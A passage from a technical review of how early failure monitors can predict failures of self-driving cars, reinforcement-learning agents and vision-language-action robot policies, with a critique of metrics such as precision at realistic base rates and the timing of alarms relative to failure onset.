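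The state predictor's errors support this explanation. In undisturbed sequences, the cars drove almost twice as fast when the predictor classified them correctly as when it mistook them for failures. It seems to have learned that slow driving often precedes a disengagement, and so raised false alarms when a car was slow for other reasons. Speed can't explain everything, though, because planned speeds differed little between the two kinds of sequence. The planned paths covered 34 metres in three seconds (41 km/h) in undisturbed driving and 31 metres (37 km/h) before a disengagement.

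A stricter test would compare each disengagement with drives without one through the same junction at a similar speed. Any remaining predictive skill would come from signs of the failure itself. A predictor that only recognises junctions could still be useful, but a map of past disengagements might work as well.

Kuhn also tested two methods that need no recorded failures, and both did much worse. One compares the car's steering with that of a second driving model. Kuhn reports that Fridman and colleagues, in the original study, used it to predict disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot five seconds ahead with 90 percent accuracy. On the BMW recordings, its accuracy was 57 percent and its area under the ROC curve was 0.58, barely better than guessing. Part of the gap may arise because Kuhn had to train the second driving model on much less data. But a gap this large also suggests that accuracy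 on one car and one set of roads is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

### Alarms per hour of driving

Half of the sequences in Kuhn's test end in a disengagement. At that base rate, a recall of 86 percent and a false-positive rate of 15 percent give a precision of 85 percent. On the road, however, almost all ten-second stretches are uneventful. The thesis doesn't report the number of disengagements per hour, so the table applies the base-rate formula to three assumed rates, counting each ten-second stretch as one case.

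| One disengagement every | Share of ten-second stretches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 8.9% |
| hour | 0.28% | 1.6% |
| 10 hours | 0.03% | 0.2% |

In every row, the predictor raises just over 50 false alarms an hour, almost one a minute. A driver would soon ignore such a system or switch it off, even though seven seconds would be enough warning for the driver in the earlier braking example.

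For half of the alarms to be correct at one disengagement an hour, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.24 percent. Kuhn's test is too small to find a threshold that achieves this, because one false alarm among its roughly 260 undisturbed sequences is already a rate of 0.4 percent. Adding many more undisturbed sequences would make the test large enough, and months of test drives contain plenty of them.

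A gentler response could make more false alarms acceptable. Kuhn proposes that the car switch to more cautious driving when the failure score passes a threshold, then check whether the score falls. Slowing slightly once a minute would be a nuisance, but a much smaller one than asking the driver to take the wheel.

Hecker and colleagues also measured the burden on the driver by comparing two ways of handing control to a human for the same total time. One handed over the scenes to which their two-second predictor gave the highest failure scores, and the other handed over control at regular intervals. They repeated the comparison for several shares of manual driving and three definitions of failure, each a limit on how far the model may deviate from the human driver's steering or speed.

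| Share of driving done by the human | Safety gain if a failure is an error of 5° or 2 km/h | 7° or 3 km/h | 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 23% | 53% |
| 25% | 19% | 65% | 154% |
| 40% | 35% | 116% | 350% |

Hecker and colleagues don't define the safety gain exactly, but the figures make sense if it compares the number of failures left under the regular schedule with those left under the predictor. On that reading, when a human does a quarter of the driving, the regular schedule removes 25 percent of failures. The predictor removes about 37 percent under the strictest definition and 70 percent under the loosest.

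The definition of failure therefore affects the result as much as the amount of manual driving does. Hecker and colleagues suggest that small deviations are hard to predict because they are partly noise in how people drive. Their driving model also receives no route, so it has no information about which way the human will turn at a junction. Many of its "failures" there are reasonable outputs given the unknown destination, and a failure predictor can catch them by flagging junctions.

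The test is also easier than live use, because it ranks all the scenes before choosing which to hand over to a human driver. A car on the road has to decide at each moment, using a threshold fixed in advance, so the share of manual driving would vary with the route and the weather.

### Unusual images as a warning

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor that needs no examples of failures. It estimates how unusual the current camera image is, on the assumption that a driving model is more likely to fail in conditions it hasn't trained on.

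SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. After training only on images of normal driving, it reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixel values x and the reconstructed values x′:

d = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

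where n is the number of values in the image. SelfOracle averages this error over recent images, so that a single odd one doesn't set off the alarm, and uses the result as its failure score.

To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and place the threshold θ where the fitted distribution F satisfies

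F(θ) = 1 − ε,

so that a share ε of normal images should lie above it. With ε at 5 percent, the best version of the monitor raised false alarms in 4.6 percent of windows in normal conditions, close to the target. Unlike a conformal threshold, this one depends on the errors following the assumed curve.

The tests used three publicly available driving models on three simulated tracks. All the models could drive several laps in normal conditions without a mistake. Stocco and Calzana ran 63 two-lap simulations with rain, snow, fog, changing daylight or a combination of these, and nine in normal conditions. They counted a collision or a departure from the road as a failure, and their dataset contains 765 failures.

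### A strict rule for early alarms

Stocco and Calzana count an alarm as correct only if it leaves time to respond. They divide the recordings into windows of 30 images, about three seconds each. They leave out a reaction period of 50 images, more than four seconds, between the window in which the alarm has to sound and the failure. In the standard notation, the lead time Δtₗ is 50 images and the prediction period Δtₚ is 30.

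A crash counts as a miss if the failure score first passes the threshold only 40 images beforehand, even though that gives more than three seconds of warning. SelfOracle's recall counts only alarms that leave enough time for a response of about four seconds. Recall in the checkpointing studies is likewise limited to timely alarms.

Stocco and Calzana also leave out the 60 images recorded after each failure, while the car returns to the road. When one failure follows soon after another, the second may have no usable window before it. This is probably why the test has only 526 pre-failure windows for 765 failures.

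The best results came from a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the codes, and from a much simpler autoencoder with a single hidden layer. The figures for the variational version, pooled over all three driving models, are:

| Target false-alarm rate ε | Recall | False-positive rate in unusual conditions | Precision | False-positive rate in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
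| 5% | 77% | 12% | 28% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5% | 32% | 0.2% |

The stricter threshold loses more than a quarter of the correct alarms but hardly improves precision. Stocco and Calzana report 77 percent recall with a 1 percent false-alarm rate in normal conditions in their introduction, but they report a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent at the threshold that achieves this recall in their detailed results.

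The false-positive rate of 12 percent also excludes repeated false alarms. Once a false alarm has sounded, Stocco and Calzana drop any that follow it without a break, because the car would already be responding. A version of the monitor that raised no alarms was scored on 16,242 uneventful windows, but the variational version was scored on only 8,649. If the other 7,593 were all repeated false alarms, the alarm was on in about 53 percent of uneventful windows. A randomly timed alarm that was on this often would catch about half of the failures, so the recall of 77 percent would be a much smaller improvement over chance than a comparison with 12 percent suggests.

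SelfOracle's precision falls as the driving model improves, because the base rate of failures drops. Of the three driving models, Chauffeur failed least often, with 121 windows before failures compared with 196 and 209 for the other two. SelfOracle had its highest recall (81 percent) and lowest false-positive rate (10 percent) on Chauffeur, but its precision was only 20 percent, compared with 32 to 33 percent on the others. Heavy rain looks equally unusual whichever model is driving, so SelfOracle raises the same alarms, and they are false if the model copes with the rain.

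### Why SelfOracle's accuracy hardly falls with distance

Stocco and Calzana repeated the test with different reaction periods. The area under the precision-recall curve hardly fell as the reaction period grew to 60 images, or about six seconds. They had expected a larger drop, and warn that the result may be partly due to their tracks, which were designed so that the unusual conditions build up gradually.

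The rain, snow and fog varied between their weakest and strongest over 60 seconds, so the weather six seconds before a crash was usually almost as bad as at the crash. SelfOracle therefore received nearly the same evidence at both moments. The weather is a persistent cause, like the dirty camera in the earlier example.

The nearly flat curve is not evidence that a monitor could predict sudden hazards six seconds ahead, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. A fairer test would introduce some hazards suddenly and report the results for sudden and gradual hazards separately.

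Later work gives another reason not to apply simulator results to real cars. Kuhn reports that Michelmore and colleagues predicted crashes in a simulator several seconds ahead from a steering network's uncertainty. He adapted the method to BMW's recordings, using the disagreement between five copies of the network as the failure score. This score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, and seven seconds before a disengagement it did no better than chance. Kuhn didn't test SelfOracle, and a disengagement isn't a crash, so this is only indirect evidence about SelfOracle.

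An earlier experiment with a small remote-controlled car shows where an autoencoder can work well. According to Kuhn, Richter and Roy trained an autoencoder on images from the hallways in which the car had learned to drive. It classified every new hallway as unfamiliar, and the car avoided collisions by driving more slowly there. A false alarm only slowed the car, and the new buildings often looked very different from the one where it had learned to drive. Kuhn points out that public roads look more alike, and that often only a single object on them is new and appears briefly.

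Stocco and Calzana have not shown that SelfOracle can prevent crashes in this way, because they applied it to recordings after the drives had ended and left the response to an alarm for future work. Their simulator would allow the test described earlier, in which researchers restart the drive from the moment of the alarm, with and without a response.

### Collisions filmed by dashcams

*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes a collision benchmark that uses real crashes. Nexar's dashcams save a recording when they detect hard braking or sudden acceleration. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these recordings, and the published training set contains 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 uneventful clips, each about 40 seconds long.

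Near-collisions count as positive cases, so a warning isn't scored as a false alarm if the driver then brakes in time to prevent a collision. However, a high score doesn't show how well a predictor can tell collisions from near-collisions.

Ten annotators marked the event in each dangerous clip and the alert time, the earliest moment when an attentive driver should intervene. They often disagreed about the alert time, so Moura and colleagues used the second-latest of the ten answers. The interval from alert to event averaged 1.6 seconds, with a maximum of 4.5 seconds. In some clips it was only a few frames, too short for any person to react.

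These intervals suggest that a person who first had to take over from an automated system could have avoided few of the collisions. At 50 km/h, with the delays and braking force of the earlier example, such a driver needs a warning 4.2 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, while an automatic brake needs about 1.5 seconds. However, using the second-latest answer makes the intervals rather short, and a predictor may detect signs that most annotators missed.

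### Half a second, one second and one and a half

The test set consists of 1,344 clips of about ten seconds, cut from 568 videos. Each dangerous video yields up to three clips, which end 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before the event. A predictor gives each clip a failure score, and the benchmark calculates average precision separately for each lead time. The final score is the mean of these three values.

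Random guessing would score about 0.5, because half of the clips are uneventful. Suppose a predictor reaches an average precision of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.85 at the three distances (these numbers are invented). The last column of the table shows what an alarm at each distance would achieve for a car that is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle and has the automatic brake from the earlier example.

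| Clip ends before the event | Average precision (invented) | Result of automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.92 | Collision at 45 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 0.91 | Collision at 31 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 0.85 | Car stops just in time |

The mean of the three scores, 0.89, gives equal weight to an alarm that prevents the collision and one that reduces the impact speed by only 5 km/h. A predictor with the first and last scores swapped would have the same mean but would be more accurate at the distance where an alarm can prevent the collision.

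Scores on this benchmark probably understate how much accuracy a predictor loses as lead time grows, because the three groups contain different events. Moura and colleagues include a dangerous video in the 1.0- or 1.5-second group only if its alert time is earlier than that point before the crash. If a car pulls out 0.8 seconds before the crash, the video appears only in the 0.5-second group. The groups with longer lead times therefore lack the most sudden collisions, which are the hardest to predict early. Comparing only the videos that appear in all three groups would show how quickly accuracy declines for the same events. To find out how many collisions a predictor could catch 1.5 seconds ahead in use, researchers would also have to count the excluded collisions as possible misses.

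Better models may help most at longer distances from the event, where there is probably more room for improvement. Comparing an older and a newer model at all three distances would test this.

### From selected clips to ordinary driving

Like Kuhn's test set, the Nexar benchmark is balanced, so precision on the road would be much lower. Suppose a predictor catches 80 percent of the dangerous clips and 90 percent of its alarms are correct. If its false-positive rate stayed the same on roads where one ten-second stretch in 1,000 led to a collision or near-collision, fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct.

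The false-positive rate might be lower on ordinary roads than on Nexar's uneventful clips. The cameras saved those clips after hard braking or sudden acceleration, so many may show situations that look dangerous. Measuring the difference would require a test on long, unselected drives that counts false alarms per hour.

Moura and colleagues also kept only events involving cars or trucks in which the impact was, or would have been, at the front of the filming car. They excluded pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, animals and stationary objects. The benchmark therefore can't measure how early a predictor would detect a child running into the road, or the stationary lorry in the braking example if the annotators had classed it as an obstacle.

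Even a perfect collision predictor would not predict the failures of a particular self-driving car, because people were driving in these recordings. They may have been distracted, and an automated car might have braked in time. It might also have crashed in clips where the human driver had no trouble. Predicting its failures requires accounting for how that car would respond, as Kuhn's path predictor does by using the car's own plans. Researchers could recreate the dashcam scenes in a simulator, let the automated car drive, and record which ones end in a collision.

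## How early can failures of reinforcement-learning agents and robots be predicted?

Whether a self-driving car fails depends partly on how the car responds. The same is true of any machine that follows a learned policy, the rule that turns each observation into an action. In reinforcement learning, an agent normally learns how much reward to expect from each action. If researchers replace the reward with a signal that is 1 at a failure and 0 otherwise, the same training method produces a safety critic, a learned estimate of discounted future failure under the current policy.

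### How the discount factor sets the warning

A safety critic gives each situation s and action a a score Q(s, a). If p(s, a) is the probability that the failure happens at this step, the score satisfies

Q(s, a) = p(s, a) + (1 − p(s, a)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy will choose there, and E is the average over what may happen if the failure doesn't come yet. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later failures count for less. After each step, training moves Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side. It doesn't have to wait for the end of the episode, because the right-hand side uses the critic's own estimate for the next situation.

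If a failure is certain to happen in k steps, the score is γᵏ, because each step multiplies it by γ. The score reaches a threshold θ about ln θ / ln γ steps before the failure. With a threshold of 0.3, that is about 11 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 120 for γ = 0.99.

The longer warning has a price. Suppose that an agent has a constant 0.005 chance of failing at each step, with nothing to distinguish one moment from another. Its score then satisfies Q = 0.005 + 0.995γQ, so

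Q = 0.005 / (1 − 0.995γ).

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a certain failure at threshold 0.3 | 11 steps | 120 steps |
| Score under a constant failure chance of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Warning of a certain failure at twice that score | 22 steps | 40 steps |

With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.3, the alarm is always on. The critic isn't wrong, since at this failure rate the agent has a 45 percent chance of failing within 120 steps, but the alarm is useless for timing a response. If the designer sets each threshold at twice the constant-risk score, the critic with the higher discount factor gives less than twice as much warning, rather than ten times as much.

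A discounted score also mixes probability with time. For γ = 0.9, a score of 0.3 can mean either a certain failure in 11 steps or a 30 percent chance of failing immediately, even though a response may prevent most failures of the first kind and none of the second. The discount gives the most weight to the nearest failures, which are usually the hardest to prevent.

Small errors matter more when the discount factor γ is high, because the estimate for a distant failure passes through many updates. If a learned critic is 1 percent too low at every step of the recursion, γ = 0.99 acts like 0.98, and the warning at a threshold of 0.3 falls from 120 steps to 60. For γ = 0.9, the same error shortens the warning by only about one step.

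*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton et al., 2016) uses a fixed window instead of a discount. It trains a classifier to recognise states within a set number of steps of a catastrophe, the "fear radius", and penalises the agent for entering them during learning. With a radius of 120 steps, an ideal classifier would output 1 throughout the window before an inevitable failure and 0.45 for the constant-risk agent. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two a full 120 steps ahead, which the discounted score can't do.

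### Predicting violations from an agent's expected rewards

A monitor can also use the reward estimates an agent already has. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trained such a monitor for three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole, and a safety violation occurs if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks between two hills to build momentum and must not cross the left border. In Highway Driving, the agent drives fast on a three-lane road for up to 30 steps and must not hit another vehicle.

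The monitor needs only the agent's Q-values, the total reward the agent expects from each available action. It groups similar situations by dividing each Q-value by a constant d and rounding up. With two actions and d = 0.2, Q-values of 7.05 and 7.38 become 36 and 37, as do 7.13 and 7.31, so the monitor treats the two situations as the same abstract state. In Highway Driving, this reduced 115,730 recorded situations to 136 abstract states. A small d keeps more detail but leaves too few examples of each state to learn from, while a large d merges safe situations with dangerous ones.

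The monitor then represents the episode so far as a row of zeros and ones that records which abstract states the agent has visited. A random forest, a large set of decision trees trained on different samples of the data, estimates from this row whether the episode will end in a violation. Training used 2,200 episodes each for Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car and 4,000 for Highway Driving, of which 6 to 13 percent were unsafe. The row doesn't record the order of the states. A state also stays marked after the agent leaves it, so a near miss from which the agent recovered still affects later estimates.

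Zolfagharian and colleagues compared three alarm rules, all based on the average of the trees' estimates and the 95 percent confidence interval around it. The most cautious rule raises the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50 percent, another when the average does, and the strictest when the lower end does.

These intervals measure how much the trees disagree, not how uncertain the outcome is. If 100 trees vote "safe" or "unsafe" and are almost evenly split, the interval extends about 10 percentage points either way. The three rules are then equivalent to thresholds of about 40, 50 and 60 percent on the same score. With 10,000 trees, the interval would shrink to 1 point either way and the rules would almost coincide, but the outcome would be just as uncertain.

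The test used 1,000 new episodes of each task, including 99 violations in Cart-Pole, 132 in Mountain-Car and 59 in Highway Driving. The table shows how many steps before the violation the alarm sounded, on average.

| Task | Value that has to reach 50% | Mean steps left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Upper end | 104.5 | 11 |
| | Average | 96.5 | 2 |
| | Lower end | 83.4 | 0 |
| Mountain-Car | Upper end | 74.2 | 2 |
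| | Average | 62.7 | 1 |
| | Lower end | 50.8 | 1 |
| Highway Driving | Upper end | 3.1 | 46 |
| | Average | 2.9 | 40 |
| | Lower end | 3.0 | 38 |

In Cart-Pole, the most cautious rule gave 21 more steps of warning than the strictest one, but also raised 11 false alarms in about 900 safe episodes. In Mountain-Car, it gave 23 more steps of warning, with one extra false alarm. The monitor caught every violation in both tasks when using this rule.

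These two tasks are unusually predictable. The agents always choose the same action in the same situation, and the standard simulators add no randomness after the start, so the starting position determines whether the episode will end in a violation. In one Mountain-Car example, the agent set off in the opposite direction from the one it took in successful episodes and later built up too much speed to stop before the border. To predict the violation, the monitor only had to recognise this course.

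Highway Driving is closer to a real prediction problem, because the agent observes only nearby vehicles. In an example from the paper, a slower vehicle appeared ahead after the agent changed lanes. The estimated probability began to rise at step 12 and passed 50 percent at step 14. No monitor of this agent could have raised an alarm about that vehicle before it came into view.

In Highway Driving, the strictest rule's alarms come slightly earlier in the episode on average than the cautious rule's, at step 3.6 instead of 4.0. Within a single episode, the strictest rule can't raise an alarm first, because the lower end of an interval never reaches 50 percent before the upper end. The average covers only alarms that preceded a violation, so the strictest rule probably missed some violations that the cautious rule caught late in the episode.

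### Why 96 percent precision can mean 47 percent

In Highway Driving, the monitor caught 40 of the 59 violations and raised 46 false alarms, a precision of 47 percent (40 of 86 alarms). Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of 96.3 percent after step 10.

Most of the difference comes from weighting. Their figure averages the precision of the alarms with the precision of the "safe" verdicts, in proportion to the number of unsafe and safe episodes. The monitor passed 914 episodes as safe, and 895 of them were, which is 98 percent. The weighted average is

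0.941 × 98% + 0.059 × 47% = 95%.

The monitor's 93.5 percent accuracy depends almost entirely on the safe episodes. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 94.1 percent of episodes, which is slightly better.

The remaining gap between 95 and 96.3 percent is probably because the paper scores the prediction at a single step. If the alarm sounds at step 4 and the estimate has fallen again by step 10, the prediction at step 10 is correct, but in use the agent would already have braked. The table's false-alarm counts include such cases.

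Scoring at step 10 is also late for this task. The cautious rule's correct alarms came at step 4 on average, three steps before the collision, so the collisions it caught typically happened around step 7. Many collisions had therefore happened before the monitor reached its reported accuracy.

Recording how often the agent had visited each abstract state, instead of only whether it had, made predictions at later steps more accurate. With the cautious rule, it also lengthened the average warning from 3.1 to 4.0 steps, but raised the number of false alarms over whole episodes from 46 to 67. A designer who judged the two versions by their accuracy at step 20 would prefer the one that counts visits, although it would interrupt safe drives more often.

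Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode run to its end after an alarm, so they knew the true outcomes. They didn't test whether braking or another response would have prevented the violations. In Cart-Pole, 100 steps are half of the longest possible episode, which leaves plenty of time to respond. In Highway Driving, some alarms came only one step before the collision.

### What monitors of robot policies measure

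Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model often plans a chunk of several movements, and the robot carries out the first few before the model plans again. Researchers have built failure monitors for these robots from three kinds of signal: the model's internal features, the novelty of its inputs and the disagreement among its proposed movements.

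*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that uses the model's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer just before it produces a movement. In a plot of these features, failing attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region. In one example, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. A small network converts the features at each step into a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores over the attempt. Another version uses an LSTM instead. Each version takes less than a millisecond per step but needs recordings of both successful and failed attempts for training.

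FAIL-Detect, a monitor by Xu and colleagues, needs data only from successful attempts. Its best failure score, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn observations from these attempts into standard normal noise. The network usually turns unfamiliar observations into values much further from zero, and the score is the sum of the squares of these values. The network receives only the last two observations so that it doesn't simply memorise the course of past attempts.

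Novelty is an imperfect sign of failure, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes FIPER, a monitor that combines novelty with a measure of disagreement. To measure novelty, one network is trained to imitate the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, using only observations from successful attempts. It imitates them accurately for familiar observations but poorly for new ones, so its error measures novelty.

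The entropy of many movements sampled from the policy for the same observation measures how much those movements disagree. It is low if they fall into a few tight groups and high if they are scattered. Variance can be misleading. Suppose that a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1). If half of the movements are at each point, their variance is 1, even though both plans are good. If the movements are scattered evenly between −1 and +1, their variance is only 0.33, although many of them lead into the obstacle. With ten equal bins, the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, so it is correctly higher for the scattered movements.

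FIPER raises an alarm only when novelty and disagreement, each summed over a short period, are both above their thresholds. If each signal alone stays below its threshold throughout 95 percent of successful attempts, the combined rule raises false alarms in at most 5 percent of them. Requiring both signals delays the alarm until the slower one crosses its threshold.

### Accuracy and detection time

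*ReAP* compares these monitors on the same simulated attempts at the ten long household tasks in the LIBERO-10 benchmark. The robot followed either π₀ or OpenVLA, two vision-language-action models. The table gives alarm times as shares of the attempt's length and counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the reported accuracies and the number of failures caught, and all figures are averages over five threshold settings. Diff-DAgger and STAC are older methods based on the policy's uncertainty about its movements.

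| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Mean alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 16% |
| | STAC | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 38% |
| | logpZO | 84% | 12% | 45% |
| | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 52% |
| | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 64% |
| | logpZO | 30% | 24% | 81% |
| | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 81% |
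| | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 33% |

Diff-DAgger gave the earliest alarms on π₀, but it also raised false alarms in almost every successful attempt. Among the other monitors, SAFE, logpZO and FIPER caught about the same share of failures at about the same false-alarm rate, so their alarm times can be compared. On average, SAFE raised its alarms 38 percent of the way through an attempt, logpZO 45 percent and FIPER 52 percent.

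The OpenVLA rows are harder to compare because the monitors' false-alarm rates differ. ReAP's own monitor raised by far the earliest alarms, but its false-alarm rate was almost four times FIPER's, and a lower threshold would have made FIPER's alarms earlier too. All the monitors were meant to meet the same five false-alarm limits, which average 15 percent, so the limits clearly held better for some monitors than for others.

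The training labels also affected the result. The original version of SAFE labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure. For this comparison, the researchers replaced these labels with a value that rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed attempt to 1 at its end, so the SAFE in the table is not quite the published monitor. On OpenVLA, the original labels gave a balanced accuracy of 80 percent, but the alarm came on average 93 percent of the way through the attempt. With the rising labels, balanced accuracy fell to 69 percent and the alarm came on average 64 percent of the way through. Changing the labels therefore traded accuracy for earlier alarms, as changing the threshold does.

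ReAP's results also depend on a threshold that varies with the share of the attempt that has passed, which nobody knows during a live attempt unless all attempts have the same length. When the threshold varied with the number of steps elapsed instead, the balanced accuracy of ReAP's image-based detector on OpenVLA fell from 74 to 65 percent, and its average alarm came later, at 69 percent of the attempt instead of 45 percent.

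Römer and colleagues report that FIPER was both the most accurate monitor and the earliest to flag failures in their own five test environments, but in *ReAP*'s comparison it was among the latest. The policies and tasks differed, and each group tuned its own system, so a ranking from one set of robots may not hold for another.

Failures are also hard to predict on new tasks. In *SAFE*, the monitor's area under the ROC curve on tasks it had not trained on was 0.78, averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator. The best alternative, which measured how close the features were to those of past successes and failures, reached 0.74. For OpenVLA, the monitor trained on seven tasks and reached 0.73 on the other three. When a different group later trained it on three tasks, it reached only 0.55 on the other seven, close to guessing. The smaller number of training tasks probably explains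 part of the drop, although the recordings also differed.

### Does the alarm come before the failure?

A robot that misses its grasp may continue for a long time before its attempt is counted as a failure. Suppose that it misses 60 percent of the way through a 535-step attempt and an alarm sounds at 65 percent. The lead time is 187 steps if measured to the end of the attempt, but the alarm comes 27 steps after the missed grasp, so the monitor has predicted the failure to complete the task but only detected the mistake that caused it.

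To tell the two apart, someone has to mark when each attempt went wrong. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected 500 attempts by each of three policies frame by frame. They marked the onset of failure when the robot first clearly stopped making progress, for example because it missed the object, got stuck or moved at random. If the robot recovered and completed the task, they marked the recovery too.

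These marks also provide better training labels. When every step of a failed attempt counts as a failure, the monitor is trained on many normal movements wrongly labelled as failures. Ma and colleagues first trained a monitor on rough labels derived from the movements themselves, such as sudden changes of plan or movements close to zero. They then hand-labelled the attempts this monitor was least certain about and trained it further. These made up 15 percent of the attempts recorded on the training tasks.

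For π₀ on new tasks, the method's area under the ROC curve was 0.91 for single moments, compared with 0.77 for SAFE, and 0.82 for whole attempts, compared with 0.68. The method brought no such gain on OpenVLA, where it scored 0.63 for single moments and 0.50 for whole attempts on new tasks. OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. A monitor trained only on the rough labels did worse than chance on π₀, and it needed the hand-made labels to correct it.

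A high score on individual time steps is evidence of good detection rather than early prediction. The labels are 0 until the onset, so a perfect monitor would raise its alarm exactly then. An alarm ten steps earlier counts as ten errors, even if it would have given the robot time to avoid the mistake. To reward prediction, the labels would also have to be positive for a period before the onset, as in the standard notation with a lead time and a prediction period.

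Ma and colleagues report that, at its most accurate threshold, their monitor's average alarm came before the average onset of failure. This doesn't show that each alarm came before its own failure. For example, if two attempts go wrong at 20 and 80 percent of their length and both alarms sound at 40 percent, the average alarm comes before the average onset of 50 percent. But the first alarm is late, and the second is so early that it may be unrelated to the failure. *SAFE* makes the same comparison and concludes only that its monitor can "potentially" detect failures before they happen.

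The examples in *SAFE* look more like detection than prediction. The alarm sounded after a robot had missed an insertion and begun moving unstably, carried on without an object it had failed to grasp, frozen, or let an object slip from its gripper. Slips may leave little evidence beforehand.

A better measure subtracts the alarm time from the failure onset within each attempt, then averages the differences. *ReAP* does this for the failures each monitor caught, using onsets estimated by a vision-language model.

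| Monitor | Average alarm on π₀ | Average alarm on OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 2% of the attempt after the onset | 5% after |
| logpZO | 10% after | 7% after |
| FIPER | 18% after | 49% after |
| ReAP | 5% before | 8% before |

SAFE's alarms on π₀ came at about the onset of failure, though the onset estimates are too rough for the smallest differences to mean much. FIPER's alarms were clearly late. ReAP's came earlier, by about 43 steps on OpenVLA, but there it also raised false alarms in 27 percent of successful attempts, and some of its early alarms in failing attempts were probably also false. Diff-DAgger had the best average, 12 percent before the onset on π₀, because it raised an alarm early in nearly every attempt.

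An alarm after the onset can still be useful because the robot can sometimes recover. Ma and colleagues found attempts in which the robot went wrong, recovered and succeeded. A robot that has missed a cup can open its gripper and try again, unless it has knocked the cup off the table. The onset marks would be more informative about lead time if they showed which mistakes the robot could still correct.

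### Forecasting the effect of a movement

Most of these monitors assess the current situation. *ReAP* also predicts what the robot's next movements will do before the robot carries them out.

Its training has two stages. First, a detector learns to turn the current camera images into a short list of numbers, and that list into a failure score. The detector is then frozen while a second network learns to predict, from the current list and the proposed movements, what the list will be H steps later. The detector scores this predicted list as it would a real one. The alarm sounds if either the present score or the forecast score is above its threshold.

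The forecaster uses the proposed movements. Replacing them with movements from another attempt at the same task lowered its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA from 76 to 67 percent. A forecaster trained without movement data reached 60 percent.

Looking further ahead didn't make the alarms earlier, though. On π₀, the researchers varied H from 1 to 30 steps.

| Steps forecast | Balanced accuracy | Mean alarm time |
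|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 46.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 46.1% |
| 20 | 82.6% | 47.5% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 47.9% |

Forecasting further ahead could bring the alarm forward only slightly, because a failed attempt lasts 535 steps. Even a perfect forecast would gain about 2 percent of the attempt at 10 steps ahead and less than 6 percent at 30. Alarms based on 30-step forecasts came slightly later than those based on one-step forecasts, which suggests that forecast errors cancelled out the gain. But all the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

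On OpenVLA, the forecaster predicted only one step ahead, but its average alarm came 41 percent of the way through the attempt, compared with 45 percent for the detector. That difference is more than 20 steps, which a one-step forecast can't explain. If the difference is real, the proposed movements probably contain evidence of trouble that isn't yet visible in the images, as a BMW prototype's planned path did before a disengagement.

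How the two scores are combined matters more than the forecast horizon. In one run on OpenVLA with 75 failed and 75 successful attempts, accepting an alarm from either score caught 62 failures and raised 21 false alarms, while requiring alarms from both caught 41 failures and raised 6 false alarms. Averaged over several runs and settings, requiring both delayed the alarm from 33 to 53 percent of the way through the attempt. FIPER also requires alarms from both of its scores, to reduce false alarms.

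The short forecast can still be valuable just before a movement that the robot can't undo. If the planned response to a predicted failure is not to carry out the proposed movements, almost no lead time is needed, because the forecast only has to arrive before the robot starts moving. In *ReAP*, computing the forecast added 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needed to plan. ContactGuard, a related monitor that *ReAP* describes, runs when the gripper is about to close. It forecasts the situation after contact and scores it before the gripper touches the object.

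ReAP has not been tested to see whether stopping at an alarm saves the attempt. In trials on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, the researchers recorded the alarms but did not let them affect the robot's actions. Balanced accuracy was between 71 and 90 percent over 40 attempts per task.

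## Can failures of language-model agents be predicted early?

A language-model agent often fails without a visible accident. It may repair the wrong part of a program or give a confident wrong answer, and nobody notices until someone runs the tests or checks the answer. Failure here means a wrong or unfinished task, so the lead time is the number of steps or tokens (word fragments that models read and write) that the agent would still have used after the prediction.

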